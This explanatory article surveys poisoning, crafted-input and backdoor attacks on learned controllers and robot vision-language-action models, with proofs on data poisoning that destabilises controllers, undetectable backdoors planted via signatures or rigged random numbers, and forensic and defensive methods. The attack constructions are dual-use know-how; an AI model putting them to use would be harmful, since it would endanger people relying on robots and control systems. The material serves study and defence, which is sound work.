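# Manipulating Learned Control Systems Through Corrupted Data or Crafted Inputs, and Detecting It Afterwards

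## What a learned controller is and how it can be steered without breaking in

A controller is the part of a machine that chooses what the machine does next, such as how far a valve opens, how hard a car brakes or where a robot arm moves. Engineers have traditionally worked out the rule for that choice from a mathematical model of the machine. A learned controller takes its rule from data instead, which may be recordings of the machine in operation, scores from trial and error, or examples of people doing the job. The rule, called the policy, maps observations (and sometimes an instruction) to actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot models, lists driving, surgical assistance, care for the elderly and factory work among the uses that developers are exploring.

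Because a learned controller depends on data, an attacker can change what the machine does without breaking into its computer, either by altering the data or by placing something in front of the sensors. Investigators who later search for a hacked computer may find nothing.

### The closed loop

Someone in a shower feels that the water is too cold, turns the tap, then feels the water again and turns the tap a little more. This is a closed loop, in which each action changes the next observation and that observation guides the next action. A control textbook from Toronto Metropolitan University gives the shower as an everyday example, along with driving a car and a thermostat heater. In an open loop, the person would set the tap to a mark and leave it there regardless of the water's temperature.

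Suppose a small motor takes over the tap. The water is 8 degrees too cold, and each notch of the tap changes its temperature by one degree. The motor turns the tap 0.9 notches for every degree of error, and this 0.9 is called the gain. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the error is 0.8 degrees after one step and 0.08 after two.

A real machine has many interacting quantities, so a matrix replaces the single factor 0.1. The matrix's largest eigenvalue magnitude, called the spectral radius, is roughly the factor by which errors grow or shrink per step in the long run. The system settles if the spectral radius is below 1 and diverges if it is above 1.

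Suppose the installer calculates the gain from recordings that somebody has edited to make one notch appear to move the temperature by only 0.4 degrees. To remove nine tenths of the error per step, the installer sets the gain to 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 notches per degree. On the real tap, where one notch moves the temperature by 1 degree, that gain multiplies the error by 1 − 2.25 = −1.25 at each step. Water that was 8 degrees too cold becomes 10 degrees too hot, then 12.5 too cold, and so on until the tap hits its stop. The edited recordings cause this even though the installer's arithmetic is right and the motor, thermometer and pipes all work.

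### Where the policy comes from

The shower motor belongs to the simplest family of learned controller, a feedback gain that an engineer computes from recorded trajectories. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, describe the general version. The machine follows

$$x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k),$$

where $x$ is its state, $u$ the control input and $k$ the time step. The controller applies $u(k) = Kx(k)$, so the closed loop is $x(k+1) = (A+BK)x(k)$, and the spectral radius of $A+BK$ settles whether it is stable. (In the shower, $A = 1$, $B = 1$ and $K = -0.9$.) The designer does not know $A$ or $B$. The designer feeds the machine a varied sequence of inputs, records the states that follow, and computes $K$ directly from the records. Older practice first fitted a model to the data, and Digge and colleagues point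 out that this step also gave engineers a natural place to notice data that made no sense. Skipping it saves work and removes the check.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns without recordings of correct behaviour by trying actions, usually in a simulator, and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five things an attacker can target: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. The reward deserves particular suspicion because it is the only statement of what the designer wants.

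Policies in the remaining family learn by imitation, usually called behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot by remote control while the system records the robot's sensor readings and the person's actions. Training then makes the recorded actions more probable given the recorded readings. The largest policies of this kind are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot actions. As Li and colleagues describe them, one component encodes the images, a language model combines them with the instruction, and a decoder produces the movement. Developers first train the image and language parts on web data, then fine-tune the whole model on robot demonstrations. One widely used collection holds about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions and 22 types of robot. Li and colleagues regard this supply chain as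 an attack surface in its own right, because developers may not have vetted all the sources.

A rollout is one complete run of a policy on a task. During a rollout, many VLAs output a chunk of several future actions from a single observation. As *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains, the robot executes the actions in a chunk open-loop, without adjusting them to new observations. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a bad movement was produced by the camera frame recorded at that moment.

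### Poisoned data, crafted inputs and break-ins

A hypothetical delivery robot, controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, carries parcels in a gripper and has begun to drop them whenever it passes a certain sign. Someone could cause this in at least three ways.

One is data poisoning, in which the attacker alters or adds training records so that the controller learns to behave as the attacker wants. Here the attacker adds demonstrations in which that sign is visible and the gripper opens. For a computed gain, the attacker would alter the recorded states. Digge and colleagues study an attacker who does this during recording, transmission or storage but leaves the input sequence alone, because the designer chose the inputs and might notice a change. In reinforcement learning, the attacker might falsify rewards.

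The poisoned delivery robot has a backdoor, which is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. Attackers can also plant backdoors without corrupting the data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), describes buyers who gather training data from outside repositories, fine-tune a model downloaded from an untrusted source, or hand the whole training job to an outside company. That company can shape the model however it likes. The buyer may still test the model on private data, but a backdoored model can pass if the trigger never appears in that data.

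The attacker could also use a crafted input, which is a signal, object, message or behaviour presented at run time to make an unaltered controller act wrongly. The attacker might stick a printed patch on the sign, interfere with the sensor signal, give a misleading instruction, or use another agent's behaviour, such as a car that drifts towards a self-driving vehicle in a pattern chosen to make it swerve. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that an attacker who uses visual patches needs access to the camera view or the scene, but not to the training data.

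Finally, someone could steal a password and send the robot a command to open its gripper. This is direct intrusion, meaning unauthorised access to the computer or network that runs the controller. The US standards institute NIST (2025) draws the same boundary in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It classes poisoning as a training-stage attack and crafted inputs as deployment-stage attacks, and leaves attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity. Intrusion tends to leave traces that security teams know how to look for, such as logins, unfamiliar processes and odd network traffic, while a patch on a sign leaves none of these.

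Real cases can fall into more than one category. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes bad data getting in either through the supply chain or after the attacker has gained access to the system. A break-in at a data store in March can therefore cause a dropped parcel in September, long after anyone last used the stolen password. MITRE's *Physical Environment Access* covers another overlap, where an adversary influences a model through the place where its data is collected. A patch on a sign is a crafted input if the robot is making a delivery, but poisoning if the robot is gathering training footage.

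To use a backdoor, an attacker nearly always needs to control both the training data and the data the model later receives. According to NIST, no other attacks in the literature require both. The backdoor in *AttackVLA* (2025), for example, uses a physical object in the scene together with a particular phrase in the instruction. The need for both kinds of data helps investigators a little, since it gives them two places to look.

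### What the attacker wants, and how much the attacker knows

Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by goal. Indiscriminate attacks are meant to raise the model's errors everywhere, targeted attacks to cause errors in particular chosen cases, and backdoor attacks to cause errors when a trigger is present. These categories come from work on classifiers, and applied to robots, they mix up what the machine does wrong with when it does it.

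*TMT* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, separates them by showing three backdoors on one simulated task, in which a robot arm must put a can of soup and a can of tomato sauce in a basket. When the trigger is present, the first robot moves away from the objects. The second competently picks up and carries a "toxic box" instead. The third reaches for the right object, but then its gripper opens. All three attacks are triggered, but their effects range from general failure to a chosen action. The gripper case is close to the delivery robot, though it takes place on a simulated table rather than a pavement.

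Making a learned controller take an action the attacker has chosen seems harder than making it fail. *Physical AI* reports that most of the existing attacks *AttackVLA* evaluated caused untargeted failures or froze the robot. *AttackVLA* argues that backdoors are better suited than crafted inputs to producing chosen actions, because training can teach the model new movements. A crafted input can only trigger what the policy can already do.

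Attackers differ in what they know as well as in their goals. NIST calls an attacker white-box if they have full knowledge of the training data and the model's design, black-box if they know little and may only be able to send queries, and grey-box if they fall in between. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, and researchers use them mainly to test the worst case. An attacker who knows less can train a stand-in model, design the attack against it, and rely on the attack also working on the real model. The attacker that Digge and colleagues study does not fit any of these categories well. This attacker has the recordings but does not know $A$, $B$, or the method used to compute $K$ from the recordings, and assumes only that the designer is trying to make the system stable.

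### Why a wrong action differs from a wrong label

When a policy steers a vehicle slightly too far left, it changes the next picture it receives, whereas a photo classifier's mistake has no effect on the next picture. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how this affects policies trained on demonstrations. Small errors carry the robot into situations the demonstrations barely cover, where the policy has to act on unfamiliar observations and makes further errors.

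*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the machine itself is stable, because of feedback between the machine and an imperfect policy. The paper also finds that expert data with good coverage avoids the problem. Still, a policy can match its demonstrations closely and fail in a rollout, so comparing a suspicious policy's outputs with stored demonstrations is not enough to screen it.

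Feedback can also correct errors that an attacker causes. In the shower with the correct gain, a single false push of 8 degrees shrinks to 0.08 in two steps. The effect of a brief crafted input may fade in the same way, unless it comes at a bad moment or the attacker keeps it up. The effect of a poisoned gain does not fade like this, because the gain acts at every step. Some errors also do damage before feedback can correct them. Li and colleagues stress that a content filter can hold back harmful text, but a misapplied surgical tool cannot be taken back. Likewise, if a parcel breaks on the pavement, the robot cannot undo the damage by driving well afterwards.

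### The questions after a failure

After the delivery robot has dropped its parcels, an investigator has five questions to answer, in a natural order: whether this was an attack or an ordinary fault, when it began, which record or input caused it, what method the attacker used, and who the attacker was. Evidence that answers one question often won't answer the next, and much depends on what the investigator can obtain.

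Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, classify investigators by their level of access, using the same terms that are used for attackers. A white-box investigator has the model and its training data. A grey-box investigator has the logs and deployment records but not the model's internals. A black-box investigator has only inputs, outputs and whatever anyone could observe from outside. For the delivery robot, these would typically be the model's supplier, the delivery company and a city regulator, respectively. *Towards AI Forensics* (2020) uses "grey-box" differently. Its grey-box investigator can read traces of the network's activity from memory, which few delivery companies could do.

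**Attack or fault.** The gripper may be worn, and there may be a raised kerb under the sign. Or the people who recorded the demonstrations may have happened to set parcels down beside similar signs, and the policy picked up the habit. Dehghantanha and Homayoun insist on keeping harmful behaviour without any attack on the list of causes. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about solar panels and other small power sources. An anomaly detector shows that something is abnormal but not why, and operators who mistake an attack for a fault may carry out the wrong repair. The paper proposes reading physical measurements and computer logs together. On the robot, that means comparing the gripper's motor readings with the recorded commands. If the gripper opened without a command, the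 fault is probably mechanical. If a command arrived that the policy never issued, intrusion becomes more likely. If the policy issued it, the possible causes are the data, the scene or chance in training.

Automatic monitors can help here. A monitor's detection rate is the share of attacked cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases it flags. Both matter because attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 deliveries are attacks, a monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate will flag nine or ten of the attacks and about 500 clean deliveries.

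The problem may have begun before the first dropped parcel. Wear shows up as a slow drift in the motor readings, and the robot's camera recordings can show the day a patch first appeared. With a backdoor, the attack began when the bad records entered the training set, which could be a year before the sign went up. To date that, an investigator needs provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and what was done to it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that if the supplier has updated the model since the incident, an outside investigator usually cannot verify that the model on the test bench is the one that dropped the parcels.

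If a patch is suspected, the investigator needs the saved camera frames from before the drop, and can run the same policy on them with the sign masked out. If poisoning is suspected, the investigator has to trace the observed failure back to the training records that caused it. This traceback requires the training data, so the delivery company cannot do it alone. It can also go wrong if an ordinary fault has been mistaken for poisoning. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) compares poisoning forensics with the diagnosis of ordinary failures in systems built from several language models. Poisoning forensics looks for a small set of harmful sources, while an ordinary failure may build up over many decisions with no single cause, and methods for the first performed poorly on the second. Those experiments used software agents, but robots have the same problem, arguably a worse one because errors compound.

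Suppose the supplier finds forty demonstrations that show the sign and an opening gripper. These records point to a cause but don't show how they got into the dataset. A data vendor may have sold them, a contributor may have uploaded them, or an intruder may have edited good ones. Upload logs and older copies of the dataset can distinguish these possibilities. To check whether the fault is a backdoor or a crafted sign, the supplier can retrain without the forty records and drive the new model past the same sign. If the parcels stay in the gripper, the records are implicated. If they still fall, the sign or the pavement needs another look. One comparison is only suggestive, since two training runs can differ by chance.

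Attribution can mean naming the cause of a failure, the method of an attack or the person behind it, and a report that uses the word without specifying which may establish much less than it seems to. The forty records can identify a method but not a person. To identify a person, investigators need account records, payments, or footage of somebody putting up the sign. An upload log can only lead them to an account, and if someone had stolen that account, they would have to investigate the break-in using whatever login records the data supplier kept.

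## Mathematical proofs about poisoned data and hidden backdoors

Deciding whether a particular failure was an attack takes evidence, but proofs can settle part of the question beforehand. Researchers have proved that some corrupted data will ruin any controller computed from it, and that some tampering cannot be detected. These proofs cover every method that meets their assumptions, including methods not yet invented, but they guarantee nothing about a machine that violates those assumptions. Control theorists proved the results on feedback gains computed from recorded data, and cryptographers proved most of those on trained networks.

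### A false record that defeats every design

Digge and colleagues proved the harshest result on computed gains. Their designer holds records of the machine $x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)$, and each record lists a state, an input and the state one step later. The attacker leaves the state and the input alone and replaces the next state with

$$\tilde{x}(k+1) = x(k+1) + \delta x(k),$$

where $\delta$ is a number of the attacker's choosing. If $|\delta| \geq 2$, every gain $K$ that would stabilise the machine described by the edited records makes the real machine unstable.

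Suppose a machine has a single state that grows by a factor of 1.2 per step when left alone, so that $x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k)$. With $\delta = 2$, the attacker adds $2x(k)$ to each recorded next state. With no input, a state of 1 leads to 1.2, but the record shows 3.2. The altered data therefore describe a machine that grows by a factor of 3.2 per step. The designer chooses the feedback $u = -3.2x$, which would bring that machine to zero in one step, but it multiplies the real machine's state by 1.2 − 3.2 = −2 each time. A deviation of 1 becomes −2, then 4, then −8, and exceeds 1,000 in size after ten steps, compared with about 6 with no controller.

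No feedback that stabilises the apparent machine also stabilises the real one. The apparent machine needs a feedback between −4.2 and −2.2, and every value in that range gives a factor between −3 and −1 on the real machine.

The argument for machines with many states is nearly as short. The edited records fit a machine with $A + \delta I$ in place of $A$ and the same $B$, so the designer believes the closed loop is $A + \delta I + BK$ when it is really $A + BK$. The two matrices differ by $\delta I$, and adding $\delta I$ to a matrix adds $\delta$ to each of its eigenvalues. So for each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the real closed loop, the apparent one has the eigenvalue $\tilde\lambda = \lambda + \delta$. The designer has made sure that $|\tilde\lambda| < 1$. Then

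$$|\lambda| = |\tilde\lambda - \delta| \geq |\delta| - |\tilde\lambda| > 2 - 1 = 1.$$

This puts every eigenvalue of the actual closed loop outside the unit circle, although one would be enough to make it unstable. The designer places the apparent eigenvalues somewhere in a disc of radius 1 around zero, and the actual ones lie in the same disc shifted sideways by $\delta$. Once the shift reaches 2, the two discs no longer overlap.

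Digge and colleagues also prove that a smaller shift can't defeat every design, because the discs then overlap. With $\delta = 1.5$, the example machine appears to grow by a factor of 2.7 per step. A feedback of −2 gives 0.7 on the apparent machine and −0.8 on the real one, so both settle, but the designer has no reason to pick −2. A designer who again aims for zero picks −2.7, which gives −1.5 on the real machine and makes it unstable. The attacker needs a shift of 2 to be certain of success, but a smaller shift may well be enough against a particular design.

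Unlike earlier attacks of this sort, this one requires neither a model of the machine nor knowledge of the design method. It does require that the machine be linear, that the sensors measure its whole state, that the inputs be able to steer it to any state, and that the recorded inputs vary enough to identify a single system (engineers call such inputs persistently exciting). Varying the inputs this much is ordinary good practice, but here it works against the designer because the edited records then identify a single, incorrect model of the machine.

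It also follows that a safety margin in the design gives no protection. A designer might look for one gain that works on a range of machines around the apparent one. Any gain this search finds works on the apparent machine, so by the theorem it fails on the real one. If the range is wide enough to include the real machine, no such gain exists, and the search fails safely, before anyone switches the controller on.

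### Making the false record consistent

Someone checking the data carefully could detect this simple edit, because each state in a continuous recording appears twice, once as the outcome of one step and once as the start of the next. Suppose the example machine starts at 1 and runs without input, so its true states are 1, 1.2 and 1.44. After the edit, the first line goes from 1 to 3.2, but the second line still starts from 1.2.

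Digge and colleagues therefore give a second construction, which replaces the whole recording. It uses mixtures of the recorded data in place of the unknown $A$ and $B$, and outputs exactly the run that a machine with $A + \delta I$ would have produced from the same start and inputs. In the example, that run is 1, 3.2, 10.24, 32.77 and so on. The same eigenvalue bound holds, so the attack still defeats every stabilising design. The simpler edit remains usable when the data come from separate one-step experiments, because no state then appears twice.

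The second construction is much worse for an investigator. The false recording is identical to a genuine recording of a different machine, so checking its internal consistency cannot reveal that it is false.

Someone who checks the size of the recorded values may still notice the attack. In a simulated chemical reactor with four states, Digge and colleagues ran the attack on 15 samples with $\delta = -2$. The design software reported success, but every eigenvalue of the real closed loop lay outside the unit circle. The falsified states drifted far from the true ones within a few steps, and the gap grew exponentially. The attack still worked when measurement noise of up to 0.05 was added to the recordings, though heavier noise forced the attacker to use a larger shift.

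### Two worlds with one dataset

The consistent recording suggests a general limit on detection, and *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves one. The paper assumes that the designer stores each sensor's record separately and that the attacker can rewrite any store that is not protected. The designer knows which stores are protected, and the attacker cannot change the recorded inputs. The first proposition is that if even one store is unprotected, no detector that uses only the dataset can be certain whether an attack took place.

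For example, pipes A and B join downstream, and meter A sits on pipe A. The stored records for one moment show 2 for meter A and 3 for meter B, which could have happened in two ways. Meter B may sit on pipe B and have read 3, with nobody changing the record. Or it may sit just after the pipes join, where it measures both flows, and have read 5 before an attacker subtracted 2. The attacker keeps this up by always subtracting whatever meter A read.

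| Moment | Stored, meter A | Stored, meter B | Honest world: true reading of B | Tampered world: true reading of B | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

A detector that receives only the two stored columns must give the same verdict in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. The general proof works the same way. Shinohara and colleagues start from any honest dataset in which the sensors don't just read zero, then construct a second machine and an attack on it. The machine has the same internal behaviour, but one unprotected sensor also picks up a multiple of another sensor's reading. The attack subtracts exactly that multiple.

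The result rules out a detector that is guaranteed to be right, even with more sensors and even when the attacker is known to have had access to only a few of them. It still allows for detectors that are right most of the time.

Unprotected records cannot rule out any machine that the protected records allow, because an attack could account for any difference between an unprotected record and what that machine would have produced. Shinohara and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants the best worst-case guarantee can do no better than to ignore the unprotected records.

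The same argument applies to safety limits. If the flow at meter B must never exceed 4, the stored value of 3 looks safe, but the records are also consistent with a true flow of 5. Shinohara and colleagues note that the real machine does not necessarily break the limit. They recommend keeping the readings from every sensor used in a hard safety limit in protected storage.

### Protected sensors and clean measurements

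Since the dataset alone can't answer the question, Shinohara and colleagues use information from outside it. Their controller, Secure DeePC, builds on data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), which makes predictions directly from recordings. At each step, DeePC finds a mixture of recorded stretches that matches the last few inputs and readings, uses the same mixture to predict the next few, and picks the inputs with the best predicted outcome. If the machine is linear and free of noise, and the recordings are varied enough, DeePC chooses the same inputs as predictive control with a perfect model.

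Secure DeePC first runs on the protected records alone, adding a tiny random signal to the inputs so that they vary enough to learn from. Meanwhile, it collects fresh readings from every sensor, including those whose old records are suspect. From these readings it derives a fixed linear rule for calculating each unprotected reading from recent inputs and protected readings. It applies the rule to the old protected records to reconstruct what the unprotected ones should have contained, then runs ordinary DeePC on the repaired data.

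In the tampered world, the rule would give 5 for meter B at the first moment, where the stored record has 3, so the attacker added −2. The method therefore repairs the data and shows which entries the attacker changed and by how much, except in a short stretch at the start of the recording, where the rule has no earlier readings to work from. This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because the fresh readings are not part of the dataset.

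Shinohara and colleagues tried this on a simulated pendulum balanced on a cart. The records of the cart's position and the pendulum's angle were protected, and the attacker subtracted the position from the record of the cart's speed. A version of ordinary DeePC that tolerates some noise diverged in all 20 trials. A controller that dropped the speed record followed its target well but broke the speed limit twice, because its calculation did not include speed. Secure DeePC overshot the limit slightly at the start and then kept to it. For this set-up, the paper's formula guarantees enough variation in the inputs within 39 steps, or just under four seconds.

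The scheme depends on many conditions, however. The protected sensors and the inputs must together determine the machine's whole state. The fresh readings must be clean, so an attacker who also tampers with the live sensors defeats the scheme. The machine must be linear, and there must be no noise, because noise makes exact recovery of the rule impossible. The optimisation must also find an allowed input at every step. Shinohara and colleagues leave noise and combined attacks to future work. Their procedure for choosing which sensors to protect starts from an attack-free dataset, which a designer who already suspects the archive may not have.

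### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

On a nonlinear machine, the eigenvalue argument holds only near the operating point, where a linear approximation is accurate. The poisoned controller would still push the machine away from that point, but the machine might end up oscillating within bounds, so endless divergence is no longer guaranteed. The limit on detection still holds, because its proof constructs two linear machines that produce the same records, and allowing nonlinear machines only adds to the machines that could have produced them. Secure DeePC is affected most, because it relies on recovering a fixed linear rule, which a nonlinear machine generally doesn't have.

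Digge and colleagues assume that the sensors report the entire state. Their theorem doesn't directly apply to partial measurements, but that is no evidence that the controller is safe. The detection limit does not depend on this assumption, because Shinohara and colleagues allow sensors that report only part of the state.

Shinohara and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything about the machine and the data, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. But their two-worlds attack only requires the attacker to read one record, rewrite another, and subtract one from the other. The result is always a record that some linear machine could have produced without tampering. The limit on detecting tampering with certainty therefore holds even when the attacker knows little.

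The claim that unprotected records are useless is less robust, because it depends on the attacker being able to write anything at any time. If the designer can assume that a long enough stretch of the recording is clean, it is again possible to detect an attack with certainty from the data alone.

Dropping the assumption of **no physical prior knowledge** makes the most difference. Most engineers know something about their machine before they see any data. If a machine settles by itself, every eigenvalue of $A$ is smaller than 1 in magnitude, and after a shift of 2 or more, every eigenvalue of $A + \delta I$ is larger than 1 in magnitude. The shifted records of a tank that cools to room temperature would therefore describe a tank that is unstable in every mode. An engineer who knew only that the tank cools could tell that the records were wrong.

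The case is less clear for an unstable machine. With $\delta = -2$, the example machine, whose state grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, would appear to have a factor of −0.8, so it would seem to settle by itself with a slight wobble. The designer might reasonably leave it alone. Only someone who knows that the state should grow steadily, without changing sign at each step, would then spot the fraud.

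Knowing where the sensors are placed is not enough to rule out tampering. An engineer could inspect the pipes to see whether meter B sits before or after the join. But even if it sits on pipe B alone, the pipe may have carried 5 and the attacker may have subtracted 2 from the reading. To rule that out, the engineer also needs to know how the machine behaves, such as how much the pump can push through pipe B. Shinohara and colleagues point out that engineers with a model of the system and redundant sensors can detect and identify this kind of tampering.

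Partial knowledge may leave gaps in detection. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports a numerical experiment in which an attacker who knew the plant, the design method and the detector raised the closed loop's spectral radius to 2.674 while the anomaly score stayed near zero.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

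The owner of a trained neural network can often inspect every weight, but inspection may not reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model, keeps a secret key, and sells customers a service that changes a few digits of their application so that the model always approves it. The bank wants to test for this kind of backdoor before it accepts the model.

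The paper defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from one that an honest trainer would have produced. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Proofs of undetectability always rest on an assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. The paper gives two constructions, for different kinds of tester.

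One construction uses digital signatures to hide a backdoor from a tester who can only send the model inputs and look at its answers. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can verify with the matching public key. The malicious trainer adds a signature checker alongside the ordinary classifier and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check, so the classifier answers as usual, but a valid signature makes the added part override the answer. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

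This construction works on any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. A tester who could read the network might notice the checker, which is not hidden, but still could not produce a trigger.

Seeing old triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones, so an investigator who recovered ten triggered inputs from a robot's memory could not make an eleventh. In principle, this could help identify the attacker, because anyone who can produce a new trigger must hold the key or have got the trigger from someone who does.

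The other construction defeats a tester who has the weights and the training data, but it covers only particular small networks. The main case is a network with one hidden layer of cosines, which computes

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right).$$

In the standard method for such networks, called random Fourier features, the trainer draws the $g_i$ at random and keeps them fixed, so only the output weights $w_i$ come from the data. The malicious trainer changes only the random draw, using numbers that look properly random but conceal a secret direction. Adding the secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which flips its sign and so flips the final answer. To tell the false random numbers from real ones, a tester would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum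 computers. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs) relies on the difficulty of finding a small, fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

A bank might demand mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training method on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored model, because the company can plant the backdoor through its choice of random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank supply the random numbers or have several independent parties generate them jointly. An investigator's record of a training run is therefore incomplete unless it includes the source of the random numbers.

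The finding also weakens certificates of robustness. Suppose a training method guaranteed that no small change to an input could flip an answer. A backdoored model could pass every efficient test for having been trained that way, even though every input would have some small change that flips the model's answer.

The white-box construction triggers its backdoor by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who has a triggered input and its clean original can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. A robot's logged camera frames might include something close to such a pair. The black-box construction does not have this weakness.

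How far these proofs apply to robots is unclear. They cover classifiers that give one of two answers. The decision to open or close a gripper has that form, so the signature construction applies to it in principle. However, the signature's bits must stay intact, and a camera adds noise. Goldwasser and colleagues say error-correcting codes can make the trigger survive some disturbance, but they did not test this on physical sensors. The white-box proofs cover networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are drawn at random and then stay fixed, whereas developers usually train all the layers of a policy. Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive ordinary training.

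They did settle the corresponding question for signatures. Any network can be rebuilt, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function and gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged. Fine-tuning such a network would not remove a backdoor.

### Cleaning a model without testing it

An owner might still be able to disable a backdoor that no test can find. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2022 to average the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input, a technique called randomised smoothing. Inputs that are close together then get nearly the same answer, so a small secret change no longer has much effect. A trigger that changes the input by much more than the copies vary still works, but making the copies vary more widely reduces the model's accuracy on all inputs.

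*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a further gap in smoothing. A malicious supplier could sell a tax authority a fraud detector with a secret list of people whose returns always pass. The supplier can corrupt the model's answers for a whole neighbourhood of returns similar to each listed person's. Averaging over the neighbourhood then gives the corrupted answer again, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changes because the neighbourhood is so small.

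The 2024 paper takes a different approach, which it compares to washing one's hands without first checking for germs. The idea goes back to 1980s work on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program that adds numbers modulo 100 is wrong on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To find 20 + 30, one can choose a random number, say 57, and have the program compute 20 + 57, which is 77, and 30 − 57, which is 73 modulo 100. The program then adds 77 and 73 to get 50. This can give the right answer even if the program is wrong on 20 + 30, because it never computes that sum directly. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the majority result makes an error very unlikely.

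The same method works on a model if the correct answers have enough structure. If they are close to a linear function, the owner can work out the answer at a suspicious point from the model's answers at several random points, each chosen to look like an ordinary input. The attacker can't have corrupted many ordinary inputs without spoiling the model's accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of this for answers close to linear functions and to polynomials. They also prove a stronger version, which produces a complete clean model, for a class of yes/no functions that includes shallow decision trees and functions of only a few input variables. All of these procedures only query the model, so the owner does not need its weights.

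The assumptions are about the world rather than the model, which is an advantage because the attacker controls the model but not the world. Some assumption about the data is unavoidable, since the paper proves that no such procedure can work for every distribution of inputs. The procedure guarantees that the cleaned answers will be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor, but not that the answer to any particular input will be correct.

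This seems unlikely to protect a robot soon. A feedback gain is a linear function, so a network trained to imitate one might qualify, but then the owner could easily fit the gain again. A policy that turns camera images into arm movements is unlikely to be close to a linear function or a shallow decision tree.

Cleaning a model also doesn't help an investigator determine whether anyone attacked it, and discarding the original destroys the evidence.

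### Backdoors that arrive through the data

Both 2022 constructions require the attacker to train the model or tamper with it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only corrupt the training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko studies the hidden rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, and whether the attacker could plant one that the owner can never work out.

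An attacker cannot plant a trigger rule that no efficient procedure could learn from examples, provided that the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. To plant a rule this way, the attacker labels some examples as triggers and others as harmless, and training on them produces a model that applies the rule correctly to new inputs. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from labelled examples, and an owner who has as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to learn the same rule. A secret key doesn't change this, because it can affect the weights only through the same labels.

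Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one experiment, the trigger rule was whether the number at a secret position was in the upper half of its range. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models separated triggers from harmless lists with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists. The defender's reconstructions scored 85% to 93%, so keeping the position secret did not hide the rule. In another experiment, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new lists. The defender's reconstructions also did no better than chance, so this rule stayed hidden, but the attacker could not use it.

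The result assumes the owner already has representative, correctly labelled examples of the trigger, and getting them may be the hardest part. Kaneko tried to obtain them with an existing search method, which looks inside a model for text that sets off the backdoor. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings. When the trigger required ten strings to appear together, most runs failed to reconstruct the rule to within 5% error, even with 10,000 examples.

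For the delivery robot that drops parcels near a certain sign, an investigator may have two or three recorded drops, far fewer than the attacker's forty poisoned demonstrations. But if the supplier traces the failure back to those demonstrations, it could in principle use them to work out which other signs would open the gripper. This is an extrapolation from language models, since Kaneko did not test a controller.

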